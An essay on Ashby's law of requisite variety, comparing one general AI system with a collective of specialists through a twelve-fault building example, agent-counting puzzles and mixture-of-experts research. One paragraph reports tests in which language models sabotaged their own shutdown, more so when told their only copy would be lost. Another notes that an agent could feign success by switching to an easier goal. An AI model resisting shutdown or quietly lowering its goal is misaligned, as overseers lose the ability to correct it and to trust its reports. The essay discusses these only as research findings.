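# One general machine or many specialised ones: the variety of responses each needs

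## What is being compared: one general machine and a collective of specialists

An automatic system that keeps something in working order, whether a building, a power grid or a company's accounts, needs a suitable response to each kind of trouble it meets. Builders can make one system that deals with every kind of trouble, or several that each deal with one kind and share the work. Artificial intelligence now offers both options. A large language model, a program that learns from text and can answer questions, write code and operate other software, takes on many different kinds of task, while a fraud detector or a chess program does one thing. Do the two arrangements need the same range of responses? If there are several systems, must each have the full range, or is it enough that they cover it together?

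The requirement goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things). Under his law of requisite variety, a controller with few responses can hold outcomes steady only to a limited extent.

"The same range" can mean three different things. It may mean equally many responses, in which case the question is whether several systems must have a hundred between them if one system needs a hundred. It may mean the very same responses. A French phrase book and a Japanese one may each have five hundred phrases, but neither can replace the other. Or it may mean equally large stored contents. Two calculators can give the same answer to every multiplication of two-digit numbers but store different amounts, because one looks the product up in a table and the other works it out by a short procedure. The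 claim that a general system must "contain" all the specialists it replaces is plausible if "contain" refers to responses, but doubtful if it refers to storage.

### The terms

Variety is the number of distinguishable states or responses in a set. It is often handier to measure variety in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm of that number, because bits add where counts multiply. For example, eight colours (3 bits) in two sizes (1 bit) make sixteen kinds of object (4 bits). The count depends on who draws the distinctions. Each arm of a two-armed semaphore can take eight positions, which gives 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell one arm from the other sees only 36. The varieties of two systems are therefore comparable only if the same distinctions apply to both.

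A disturbance is a situation in the environment that will spoil the outcome unless someone or something acts on it. A response is an action or sequence of actions that a system can produce and whose effect differs from those of the system's other responses. A regulator is whatever chooses responses to keep outcomes acceptable, whether it is one machine or several.

That definition includes sequences because current AI systems seldom finish a job in one act. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply cybernetics to AI agents, meaning language models that act and observe the result in a loop. They count decisions and action sequences among an agent's outputs, and they point out that a small set of tools the agent can combine freely may yield more variety than a larger set it can use only in fixed ways. Counting tools, or buttons on a control panel, therefore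 doesn't give the number of possible responses.

Wang and colleagues also separate this output variety, V(O), from internal variety, V(I), the number of distinguishable internal states the agent can occupy. For an environment of variety V(W) they require

min(V(O), V(I)) ≥ V(W).

An agent fails if it cannot distinguish situations that need different responses, or if it lacks a response that one of them needs. This design principle comes from a position paper that adapts it from Ashby by argument, without an experiment. Distinguishing these two requirements is still useful, though internal variety should not be confused with storage. A six-digit mechanical counter has a million possible states but contains little more than a few wheels and a carrying mechanism.

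A task set is the stated range of disturbances a system has to handle. A general machine handles disturbances of many different kinds, and a specialist handles disturbances of only one kind. A collective is several systems that together respond to the disturbances in one task set. For a fair comparison, the general machine and the collective must face the same task set. Otherwise, whichever has fewer disturbances to handle will look better for that reason alone.

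Some of the literature uses "collective" more narrowly. The 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) distinguishes three kinds of system: a single AGI whose modules learn together; a set of interlinked AI services that divide up the tasks, as in Eric Drexler's proposal; and a group of AIs that are each generally capable and can take on several roles. It calls only the last of these a "collective AGI". The difference affects whether one machine or the whole collective must meet the requirement, because a member of such a group might cover the whole task set alone, whereas specialists can cover it only jointly.

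### General over what?

"Many unlike kinds" could be read as "all kinds", but no machine meets that standard. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the idea behind that reading, that there is a single scale from narrow AI through human-level general intelligence to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Any entity with that capacity achieves some goals in some environments, and no finite entity achieves every goal in every environment, so generality comes in degrees. There are also very many kinds of goal and environment, and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to list and weigh them. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible but uses different weights will give a very different figure.

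Their examples show how uneven ability can be. A self-driving car could not make a valid chess move even with the board in clear view of its camera, and the best chess program could not navigate to city hall. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but this does not establish that they can cope with the world in general. Image classifiers that work under a huge range of conditions can still confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. People also have gaps in their abilities. They cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI's unfamiliar mixture of superhuman and subhuman performance, which can appear even within one domain, "strange intelligence".

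The claim that no finite system succeeds at everything is close to a truism. The claim that there is no single scale is easier to dispute, because it depends on different abilities being only weakly correlated. If abilities rose and fell together across AI systems, one score would lose little information, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they make the loss depend on weak correlations. Their support for weak correlations comes largely from humans and other animals, plus particular AI failures that later models may well not repeat. But the first claim is enough here, because if no system is general over everything, calling one general requires listing what it is general over.

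Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rather drop the contrast between narrow and general AI, since they see no sharp break between the two. The words remain usable if the set of tasks is stated, with "general" meaning broad over that set. A controller for a building's heating is a specialist alongside the controllers for water and power, but a generalist compared with a thermostat that can only switch a boiler on and off. A machine's generality is judged only on the tasks in the set, so a gap there counts against it, however well it performs elsewhere.

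### One machine or several?

The comparison also assumes that one can tell one machine from several, which is harder than it sounds with software. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that lets Claude, Anthropic's language model, improve the home internet connection. The Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another company's model, while a cluster of small open-source models probes the router. It is unclear whether the eighteen Claudes are one agent or eighteen, and whether the small models count separately or as parts of the rest.

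Hardware does not settle whether a system is one machine or many. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that a provider may process one conversation on several pieces of hardware, and a single chip can process several conversations at once. The paper lists the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers for the individual behind a chatbot: the model, the physical instance, the virtual instance, and the thread, which is a sequence of instances that take over a conversation from one another. Most users don't need these distinctions. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), someone may feel able to recognise Claude from its behaviour without having a view on whether separate memories and plans make simultaneous runs different agents.

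Four possible criteria for whether a system is one machine or many are shared weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model behaves), shared memory, a shared objective, and a single authority over the whole. In three ordinary cases, the number of machines depends on which criterion is used.

| Criterion | A chatbot with tools | Twenty copies of one model | A firm's separate AI products |
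|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | One model; simple tools have no weights | One | Several |
| Shared memory | One: results return to the conversation | Twenty, unless the copies write to a common store | Several, as a rule |
| Shared objective | One: the user's request | One if they split a single job, twenty if they serve twenty users | Several by task, one by the firm's profit |
| Single authority | One: the model picks the tool | One if a coordinator assigns the work, otherwise twenty | One: the firm can change or withdraw any of them |

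The test of shared weights is shaky even for a chatbot, which looks like the easy case. Applied strictly, it could count one chat as several machines. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) raises the possibility that a provider routes queries to models of different sizes, depending on their complexity. Even a single mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts at each step, and those parts can change from one step to the next.

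The objective is the difficult criterion to apply to the twenty copies. Arbel and colleagues, who are concerned with legal liability, count agents by their goals. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one leaves both content, and the law has to treat them as one agent. The twins are equally alike in both cases, so their similarity cannot determine how many agents there are.

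Whether copies of a model share an objective is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence. Arbel and colleagues cite Palisade Research's tests of whether models sabotage their own shutdown. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. They may be right, but being told that they would never run again could by itself explain why the models resisted more.

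The law has long used the criterion of authority to decide what counts as a single actor. A corporation is a shifting mix of shareholders, managers and employees, but Arbel and colleagues note that the law treats it as one actor and can hold it responsible even when nobody knows which employee did wrong. By this criterion, a firm's translation service, fraud detector and image generator are one system, even though they share no weights, memory or task.

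A commenter on *AGIs as collectives* doubts that the distinction between one AI and several is real in most cases, but offers a physical test for it. Two sets of computers count as separate AIs if both still show optimising behaviour after every cable between them is cut. By this test, twenty copies working on separate jobs would count as twenty AIs, while a chatbot and its calculator would count as one, because a calculator alone doesn't optimise for anything. However, the commenter also grades what two AIs can have in common in nine steps, from bit-for-bit identity, through the same network with no shared memory, to different architectures, and no step marks where one machine becomes two.

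The line between one general machine and a collective of specialists is partly a choice of description. Which computers exchange data, which copy holds which records and who can switch off what are matters of fact, but the describer chooses which of these facts to count by, and the purpose should guide that choice. Goals are a sensible basis for assigning liability but a poor one for measuring variety, because drawing the boundary round a whole firm turns its collective of specialists into one general machine without adding any responses.

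One way around the difficulty is to count responses instead of machines, because the total for a given set of equipment stays the same wherever anyone draws the boundary. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) similarly considers estimating the amount of computation, because AI individuals are hard to count when systems can be copies or forks of one another and can share hardware. A working rule is enough for the rest. A system is one machine if a single chooser can draw on all its responses, and a collective if separate members choose their own. By this rule, the chatbot with tools is one machine and the firm's products are a collective. The twenty copies are also a collective, but not one of specialists.

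### A building with twelve faults

For example, a building might have three domains (heating, water and power), with four possible faults in each. Each fault has one response that fixes it.

| Heating | Water | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler flame goes out: relight the burner | Pipe bursts: close the main valve | Mains supply fails: start the generator |
| Circulation pump stops: start the standby pump | Tank overfills: shut the inlet | Circuit overloads: disconnect non-essential equipment |
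| Radiator valve sticks open: isolate that branch | Pressure drops: run the booster pump | Breaker trips without cause: reset it |
| Temperature sensor fails: switch to the spare | Drain blocks: flush the line | Current leaks to earth: cut off the faulty circuit |

The task set consists of only these twelve faults. In one arrangement, a single controller handles all twelve, which makes it a general machine over this task set. In the other, three controllers each handle the four faults in one domain, and together they form a collective of specialists. The collective may also need a dispatcher, a person or device that decides which controller should handle each fault, unless the wiring already sends each alarm to the right controller.

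The comparison starts with four assumptions: faults arrive one at a time, the alarm identifies each fault correctly, no response cures any fault but its own, and no response in one domain upsets another. Real buildings break all four. For example, a power cut also stops the circulation pump, and closing the main valve may cut off the boiler's water. The set-up does not specify how a controller gets its responses. It may store them as a list of twelve or four entries, or work them out from a plan of the pipes and cables.

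## Ashby's law: the least variety that any regulator needs

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby derived his law from a game. Two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator), share a table of letters. D chooses a row. R sees the row and chooses a column, and the letter where the two meet is the outcome. R tries to make the outcome *a*.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
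| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force *b* or *c* every time.

Suppose R loses column γ. R can still get *a* in rows 1 and 2, but row 3 now contains only *c* and *b*, so at least two different letters appear if D plays every row. The same is true if R loses a different column, because each column contains each letter once, so two columns can supply the same letter in at most two of the three rows. With only one column, R has no choice, and all three letters appear if D plays every row.

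The reasoning depends on the fact that no column of the table contains the same letter twice. If R answers two rows with the same column, the outcomes must differ. To keep the outcome constant, R has to use a different column for each row, and once R has used every column, the next row produces a new letter. A table with r rows and c columns therefore leaves at least r/c different outcomes.

That number is only a lower limit. Ashby's larger example has nine rows and three columns, so the limit is three outcomes, but R can't get below five because five of the rows share no letters with one another.

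### The law in counts, bits and entropy

In its counting form, then, the law is a matter of division. Two responses can cut the variety of outcomes to a half at best, and three to a third. Logarithms turn the division into subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

Here V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, in bits. E stands for the essential variables, the quantities that have to stay within limits, such as body temperature. In the three-by-three game, V(D) and V(R) are both 1.58 bits, so V(E) can be zero, which means a single outcome. With two responses, V(E) is at least 0.58 bits, which corresponds to 1.5 outcomes. Since the number of outcomes is whole, there must be at least two.

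In *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022) write the law as an equation in which the smallest possible V(E) is V(D) − V(R) or zero, whichever is larger. The zero is a sensible addition because spare responses cannot reduce the number of outcomes below one. But the equation holds only for the most favourable tables, and Ashby's nine-row table is not one of them.

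Many disturbances come to nothing even if nobody responds. A tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to the same negligible knock. Ashby allowed for this by letting each outcome appear k times in a column, so that one response can hold the outcome steady over k different rows. The law becomes

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where K, the buffering, is the base-2 logarithm of k. With twelve disturbances and k = 3, four responses might be enough.

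Counting treats a daily fault and a once-a-century fault alike. Entropy, the measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon made the basis of information theory, weights each possibility by its probability p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Ashby proved the law for entropies too. Write H(R|D) for the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. The condition that no column repeats a letter becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The joint uncertainty of D and R can be split in two ways:

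H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

Putting H(E|R) in place of H(D|R) can only make the right-hand side larger. It is then the joint uncertainty of R and E, which is never more than H(R) + H(E). Rearranging, and subtracting K for any buffering, gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, point out that H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between response and disturbance, which measures how much the choice of response depends on the disturbance. If a regulator picks its responses at random, the mutual information is zero, however many responses it has.

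This form is closely related to the tenth theorem in Shannon's theory of communication. If noise corrupts a message, a second channel can carry corrections, but it cannot remove more noise than the information it carries. In Ashby's version the noise is the disturbance, the correction channel is the regulator, and the message is constancy, which has zero entropy. A regulator's capacity to regulate therefore cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. These orders carry about 6.3 bits a second, so the crew cannot use them to fully counteract disturbances from gusts, traffic and shoals that exceed that rate. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves a similar limit. Each bit of information that a controller gathers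 lets it remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best controller could remove without observing the system.

Girolami and colleagues caution that entropy suits a process that runs many times, with each run independent of the others. For a single run, or for runs that affect one another, they use the count instead.

### Twelve faults, twelve responses

The building with twelve faults fits Ashby's game, with the faults as rows and the twelve repairs as columns. If the repair matches the fault, the outcome is a working building. Otherwise, the fault persists. No column contains the same outcome twice, because each mismatched row leaves a different fault unrepaired. There is no buffering, so with exactly one fault at a time the building needs at least twelve responses, or 3.58 bits.

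With only six responses, the law's lower limit is two outcomes, but the building would actually have seven: it works, or it has one of six unrepaired faults. The limit is exact for twelve responses and for one, but too low for most numbers in between.

Entropy could be a misleading measure of how many responses the building needs. If the boiler flame accounts for half of all incidents and the other eleven faults share the rest equally, H(D) drops from 3.58 bits to 2.73. The building still needs all twelve responses, because a blocked drain needs flushing even if blockages are rare.

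The requirement also grows if faults can coincide. Ashby's formulation covers this because a disturbance may have several components, as when a cyclist faces traffic and a gust of wind together. If up to two of the twelve faults can occur at once, there are 12 single faults and 66 pairs, making 78 disturbances, or 6.29 bits. A controller that can carry out any two of its repairs together has 78 responses without any new equipment.

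Twelve responses are necessary but not sufficient. If an installer replaces the drain flush with a switch for the lobby lights, the controller still has twelve responses, but the drain stays blocked. One of Ashby's tables also illustrates this. It has five rows and four columns but doesn't contain the letter *c*, so R can never produce a *c*.

The controller must also choose correctly. Heylighen and Joslyn call this requirement the law of requisite knowledge in *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, an entry on the cybernetics reference site Principia Cybernetica Web. A thermostat meets the requirement because its wiring connects "too cold" to "heat". A building controller that chose among its twelve repairs at random would be right one time in twelve. In the entropy formula, H(R|D) would then equal H(R), so these terms would cancel and at least the full 3.58 bits of disturbance would get through.

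A constant outcome may still be the wrong one. For example, a controller that always floods the basement reduces V(E) to zero. Girolami and colleagues conclude that low entropy is not a sufficient goal in general, and that a designer also needs a measure of how far the result is from the intended one.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, treat requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control. The other three are the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole. They also distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but the room will still get cold if the system is configured never to run at full power. Chin and colleagues apply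 Ashby's law to effective variety, which seems right, because a controller with twelve repairs in its manual has only eleven in practice if its owner has locked the generator switch.

### Why one machine and several face the same minimum

Nothing so far has depended on whether the building has one controller or three. This suggests a short argument that both arrangements need the same minimum:

1. The task set contains N classes of disturbance, and no single response deals with two of them.
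2. Success requires an adequate response to every class.
3. So whatever does the regulating must be able to produce at least N different responses.
4. The law contains no term for the number of machines that produce them.

The minimum is therefore N for both a general machine and a collective taken as a whole, but no member of the collective needs N by itself. Each of the three specialists in the building has four repairs, but the regulator in Ashby's sense is the three together, and they have twelve.

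The number of classes is not always obvious. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler needs only two of these drinks to satisfy whoever comes, since sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B. If the cellar held brandy, Mr C could be grouped with Mrs B instead, so he belongs to no fixed class. The available drinks and the guests' tastes together determine the smallest number of drinks that serves everyone. The N in the argument must be this smallest number, which may be well below the number of disturbances.

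The minimum also depends on what counts as success. If the building's owners would accept a safe shutdown, one response (switching everything off and sending everyone home) may deal with all twelve faults. More generally, if m outcomes are acceptable and each response can produce the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the number of responses must be at least N/(k × m), where N is now the number of disturbances. A comparison that required the general machine to keep the building running but let the specialists shut it down would exaggerate how many more responses the general machine needs.

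Feedback can also reduce the variety a regulator needs. Ashby's example is a water bath with a thermostat that reacts only when the temperature starts to fall. A cold flask placed in the bath and a draught from an open door then require the same response, more heat, so the thermostat doesn't have to distinguish between them. Such a regulator can never be perfect, because it receives information about disturbances only through the errors they cause. The better it holds the temperature, the less information it receives. It is still useful because small errors in temperature do little harm and allow it to prevent large ones. Some disturbances do not leave time for this. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of someone pointing a gun at you, where you need to act before the bullet hits.

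Feedback also allows trial and error. A controller that cannot identify a fault can try its repairs one by one until the alarm stops, provided there is time and the wrong repairs do no damage. The right repair must still be among those it can try.

The count of responses also depends on their timing. Chin and colleagues say that a thermostat that measured the temperature once a year would lack temporal variety, however powerful its heater. Closing the main valve within a minute and closing it the next morning are different responses to a burst pipe. If a task in the set has a deadline, only responses that meet it count.

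Buffering, tolerance, feedback and deadlines change the minimum variety, but they change it equally for both arrangements as long as both face the same conditions. For example, a large water tank that compensates for short drops in pressure is part of the building, so it reduces the variety needed by the same amount whether the building has one controller or three. If only the collective of three has the tank, the comparison is between two different buildings as well as two arrangements.

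The argument is most likely to go wrong when the two arrangements are judged on different sets of tasks. People often judge specialists on a fixed list and a general machine on whatever may come up, which makes N twelve for the collective and unlimited for the general machine. If a gas leak counts against the single controller, it has to count against the three specialists as well. Chin and colleagues observe that the variety a system must meet is often not fully known in advance, and that a system with enough variety now may not have enough later. This makes N uncertain for both arrangements.

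The law doesn't specify how many machines make up the regulator, and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* supports this reading directly. Ashby's example is a railway signalman who has to handle several trains at once, where the problem is how the trains interact. He argued that the same game covers this case, since the disturbances, the responses and the regulator itself may all consist of interrelated parts. Three controllers can therefore act together as R. However, R in the game always sees D's move and answers with one column. Three controllers are equivalent to such a player only if information about each fault reaches the controller that can repair it and the other two don't interfere with the repair. The argument therefore gives both arrangements the same minimum variety, but it doesn't establish that twelve responses are as easy to use when they are spread over several machines.

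### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's principle a "limited tautology" and denies that it is a generally applicable law. In Dewhurst's view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may miss options when they design controllers. Dewhurst accepts it as one strategy among others, which may suit certain control problems.

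Ashby would have conceded much of the first point. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and that no new device or circuit could overthrow it, just as nobody will ever arrange three objects into a square. He also admitted that the simple cases are trite. For example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and exposure obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. The management theorist Stafford Beer answered the charge more bluntly in a 1984 paper, which the blog page *Tag Archives* quotes: "all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong". The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* similarly calls the law a very simple theorem of information theory with profound consequences.

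These replies work for the theorem, but its users tend to claim more. Beer also said that the Finance Act lacks the requisite variety to regulate tax evasion, and that police procedures lack it for crime. To support these claims about Britain, someone would have to list the tax dodges and the countermeasures, and check that no single measure, such as taxing wages before they reach the employee, stops a dozen dodges at once. Ashby similarly argued that Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", and then added that the future would have to test this. The theorem needs no test, but the assumption that governing a country resembles the table in the game does, and Dewhurst's complaint is fair on that point.

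In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn discuss a good candidate for a counterexample to the law. A bacterium looking for food can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it copes with an environment full of different dangers and opportunities. They take this as evidence against a popular version of the law, that a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. That version leaves out K, and they think the bacterium survives mostly because blind movement is usually enough to carry it somewhere better.

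The example is weaker than it looks, because "two" undercounts the responses. If sequences count as responses, ten successive choices between two actions give 1,024 of them. But Heylighen and Joslyn are right that the popular version of the law is false. The tortoise is also a counterexample to that version, while the version with K is consistent with both examples.

Ashby's law excludes nothing if anyone can explain away a counterexample by declaring that K must have been large. We can prevent this by measuring K separately, keeping the regulator to a single response and counting how many different outcomes the disturbances produce. If the building's controller did nothing, the twelve faults would cause twelve different troubles, so K is zero and the controller still needs at least twelve responses.

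Dewhurst's warning about missed options is good advice for designers, who may keep adding controls to a building that needs better insulation if they think only about matching disturbances with responses. The warning matters less when comparing one machine with several, because insulation reduces the number of responses needed in both arrangements. The equal-minimum argument uses the law only as a lower limit on a stated list, and a tautology is enough for that.

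### Does a regulator have to match everything in its environment?

In their Agent Cybernetics framework, Wang and colleagues require an agent's internal variety, as well as its output variety, to be at least as large as the variety of the environment.

Wang and colleagues describe two agents that each lack a particular response. A coding agent can only edit text, so it can't resolve conflicts between software packages, and a screen-operating agent can click and type but can't drag and drop. The building's water controller would have the other kind of shortage if the same buzzer sounded for an overfilled tank and for a drop in pressure. It would have the right repair for each problem but no way to tell which one to use.

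The condition overstates the variety needed because it makes the comparison with the environment as a whole, including differences that need no different response. Suppose that each of the twelve faults can occur on any of ten floors and that the repair is the same on every floor. The environment now has 120 distinguishable states, or 6.91 bits. Read literally, the condition calls for 120 internal states and 120 responses, although twelve of each are enough. Wang and colleagues also state Ashby's law without the buffering term, the version that Heylighen and Joslyn reject.

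The problem disappears if the environment's variety is read more narrowly, to include only differences that call for different responses. That variety is again 3.58 bits, and both halves of the condition can be justified. The controller needs twelve responses for the reasons Ashby gave. It also needs twelve internal states because, if its state determines what it does, it will respond in the same way to any two faults that put it in the same state. A later theorem by Conant and Ashby, that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, concerns how those states should correspond to the world.

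Wang and colleagues seem to need the narrower reading themselves. They note that an agent with a very large range of states and outputs has to use some of its capacity to search through them. They therefore recommend that an agent work within a compressed, task-relevant part of its range and call on the rest only when that part proves insufficient. Such an agent would spend most of its time with less variety than its environment has, and would be better for it. The need to search also counts against a recommendation on Principia Cybernetica Web that, since possible disturbances are unlimited, one should always try to maximise a system's internal variety. According to the site's own entry on requisite knowledge, more variety makes the right choice harder.

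When comparing one machine with several, using the same reading for both matters more than which reading is used. If we counted every floor for the single controller but only the kinds of fault for the three specialists, the single controller would appear to need ten times as many responses for the same twelve repairs.

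## How one machine produces many responses without storing each

The building with twelve faults needs at least twelve responses, but that number doesn't determine how much its controller has to store. For example, a machine that adds two three-digit numbers may face 900 × 900 = 810,000 different questions, since there are 900 numbers from 100 to 999. The answers run from 200 to 1,998, which makes 1,799 distinct responses. Yet the program can be very short, because the method children learn, adding column by column with a carry, needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a few instructions.

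People who ask how much a general machine "needs" may mean the number of situations it meets, the number of distinct responses it produces, or the length of the program that connects them. Ashby's law sets a minimum only for the number of responses and does not involve program length. An adding machine whose display cannot show 1,437 fails all 562 questions with that answer, whatever its program. More situations raise the minimum only if they require new responses. For example, the single response 1,099 answers 900 different questions.

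A machine that looked up every sum of two three-digit numbers in a table would need 810,000 entries of 11 bits each, or about 1.1 megabytes. That is small enough to store, but for ten-digit numbers the table would need 81 billion billion entries, while the column method of addition would stay the same.

Ashby gives a similar example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, where the responses are sequences. In any minute, a draught, sunshine or a cold object may disturb a water bath, and each disturbance has one correct response. Over 400 disturbances there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 191 digits, so a regulator that always succeeds must be able to produce as many sequences of responses. A machine with three instructions can do this by making the same three-way choice 400 times.

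A short program can produce the responses only if the task has some regularity. If every sum in the table were replaced with a number drawn at random from the same 1,799, there would be as many questions and possible responses as before, but the column method would be useless, and almost certainly no other short program would work. There are 1,799^810,000 such tables and fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so nearly all the tables need programs of almost 8.8 million bits. A machine that is general over unrelated facts, such as telephone numbers, has to store them. The amount of storage a general machine saves therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common. The no-free-lunch results on learning start from the same difficulty.

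Real tasks usually fall between addition, where a short rule produces every answer, and the telephone book, where each entry must be stored. A building controller with a plan of the pipes can follow one rule for every leak: close the nearest valve upstream. The rule is the same length whether the pipes have ten branches or a thousand, but a larger building needs a larger plan.

### Combining a few actions

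A machine can also produce many responses by combining a few parts. If it chooses one of ten tools at each of five steps, it can produce 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences. That is about 3.3 bits of choice per step and 16.6 bits over the whole sequence.

Not all of these sequences count as separate responses, because responses have to differ in effect. If the order of the steps made no difference, only 2,002 combinations would remain. Other sequences achieve nothing, such as opening a valve and closing it again. Combining tools also can't produce an effect that none of them contributes to. If all ten tools only read files, for example, no sequence of them can change a file.

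The machine must also find the right sequence among the 100,000 available. Trying them all at one per second would take almost 28 hours, and the basement would have filled with water by then. The machine needs a way to rule out most sequences without trying them, and that knowledge takes up space in the program.

### Learning a response when it is needed

A regulator doesn't need to have all its responses from the start. Ashby argued that regulators must be produced either by natural selection or by another regulator. A regulator can build one much larger than itself, so this explanation need not be circular.

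Ashby's example is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day for a year. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, so the year requires 36,500 bits of selection. If the owner can instead build a thermostat using 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat will make all 36,500 corrections. Ashby called this amplification by a factor of about 36. He compared it to a crane, whose driver supplies hardly any of the power that lifts the load. The law of requisite variety rules out direct magnification, but it allows "supplementation" from another source, here the thermometer, which keeps supplying information about the bath that the owner never has to handle.

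Learning works in the same two stages. Ashby's homeostat, an electrical device with moving needles, had a part A that reacted to disturbances and a part B that altered A. While A was unstable, B kept changing it at random until A's needles settled at the centre. From then on A could correct disturbances by itself. In this arrangement, which Ashby called ultrastability, a fast loop handles routine disturbances and a slow loop changes the fast one when it keeps failing. He thought mammals learn in a similar way, with genes building some basic regulators that then use information from the environment to develop a far more capable brain.

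Wang and colleagues propose a version for language-model agents, which can drift from their task during long jobs. The fast loop repeatedly gives the model its original instructions. If the agent still drifts, the slow loop revises the goal or requests human input. Unlike B in the homeostat, which changed how A behaved but kept the target, this slow loop may change the target itself, so an agent could appear to succeed by adopting an easier goal.

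A machine can learn a task much faster if it can learn the parts separately. Suppose the building's controller has twelve repairs for twelve faults but doesn't know which repair goes with which fault. If it can test repairs on each fault separately, it needs at most 12 × 12 = 144 trials. If it can only learn whether its whole list is correct, and the same repair may appear more than once, it may have to try up to 12¹², or nearly nine trillion, lists. Ashby thought that most systems on Earth have parts that are largely independent. For example, turning a page doesn't change the speed of the clock. He argued that regulation would be impossible in a world where everything affected everything else.

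### Experts inside one network

Many language models divide the work among internal parts. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe the design known as mixture of experts, which has become the dominant choice for large models. An ordinary model passes every token (a word or piece of a word) through one large block in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts. A small network, the router, gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the few experts that the router selects and adds their outputs, each multiplied by a weight:

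y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

Here x is the model's internal representation of the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router leaves out. The model Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of its experts for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs about 6%. Combination helps here too, because a layer that runs two of its eight experts at a time has 28 possible pairs, and two such layers in a row have 784 combinations.

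The word "expert" suggests a group of specialists inside one machine, with one for medicine and another for law, but researchers disagree about how far the experts specialise by subject. Some studies, including the OLMoE paper, have reported experts for broad fields, while others have found that routing mostly follows individual words or grammar.

Herbst and colleagues think neither description fits what the experts do. They had a language model label every expert in fourteen layers of three models, using the passages where that expert had the most effect. Another language model then used each label to pick out passages that activated the expert, and for most experts it scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many labels described narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language) or completing chemical suffixes like "-amine". A few experts were closer to subject specialists,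 including one for patents and legal documents.

They also sorted the vocabulary into between ten and 5,000 clusters, and measured how far each expert's output differed from its layer's average. In the late layers of OLMoE, the experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Part of that gap probably comes from the measure, since splitting a cluster can never reduce the measured difference, so the labels are better evidence that the experts do narrow jobs.

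Some experts are generalists. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and found that the same small group of experts received most of the routing weight whatever the subject. This group mainly handled grammar and the structure of reasoning, while experts outside it dealt with subject knowledge.

A text's subject affects which experts process its tokens, but the divisions between experts don't necessarily match those a person would choose. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) attributes this to the router being a linear function of each token's internal representation, so it has to send tokens with similar representations to similar experts. Models also differ in how much their experts specialise. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen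 model had a measurable preference for either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

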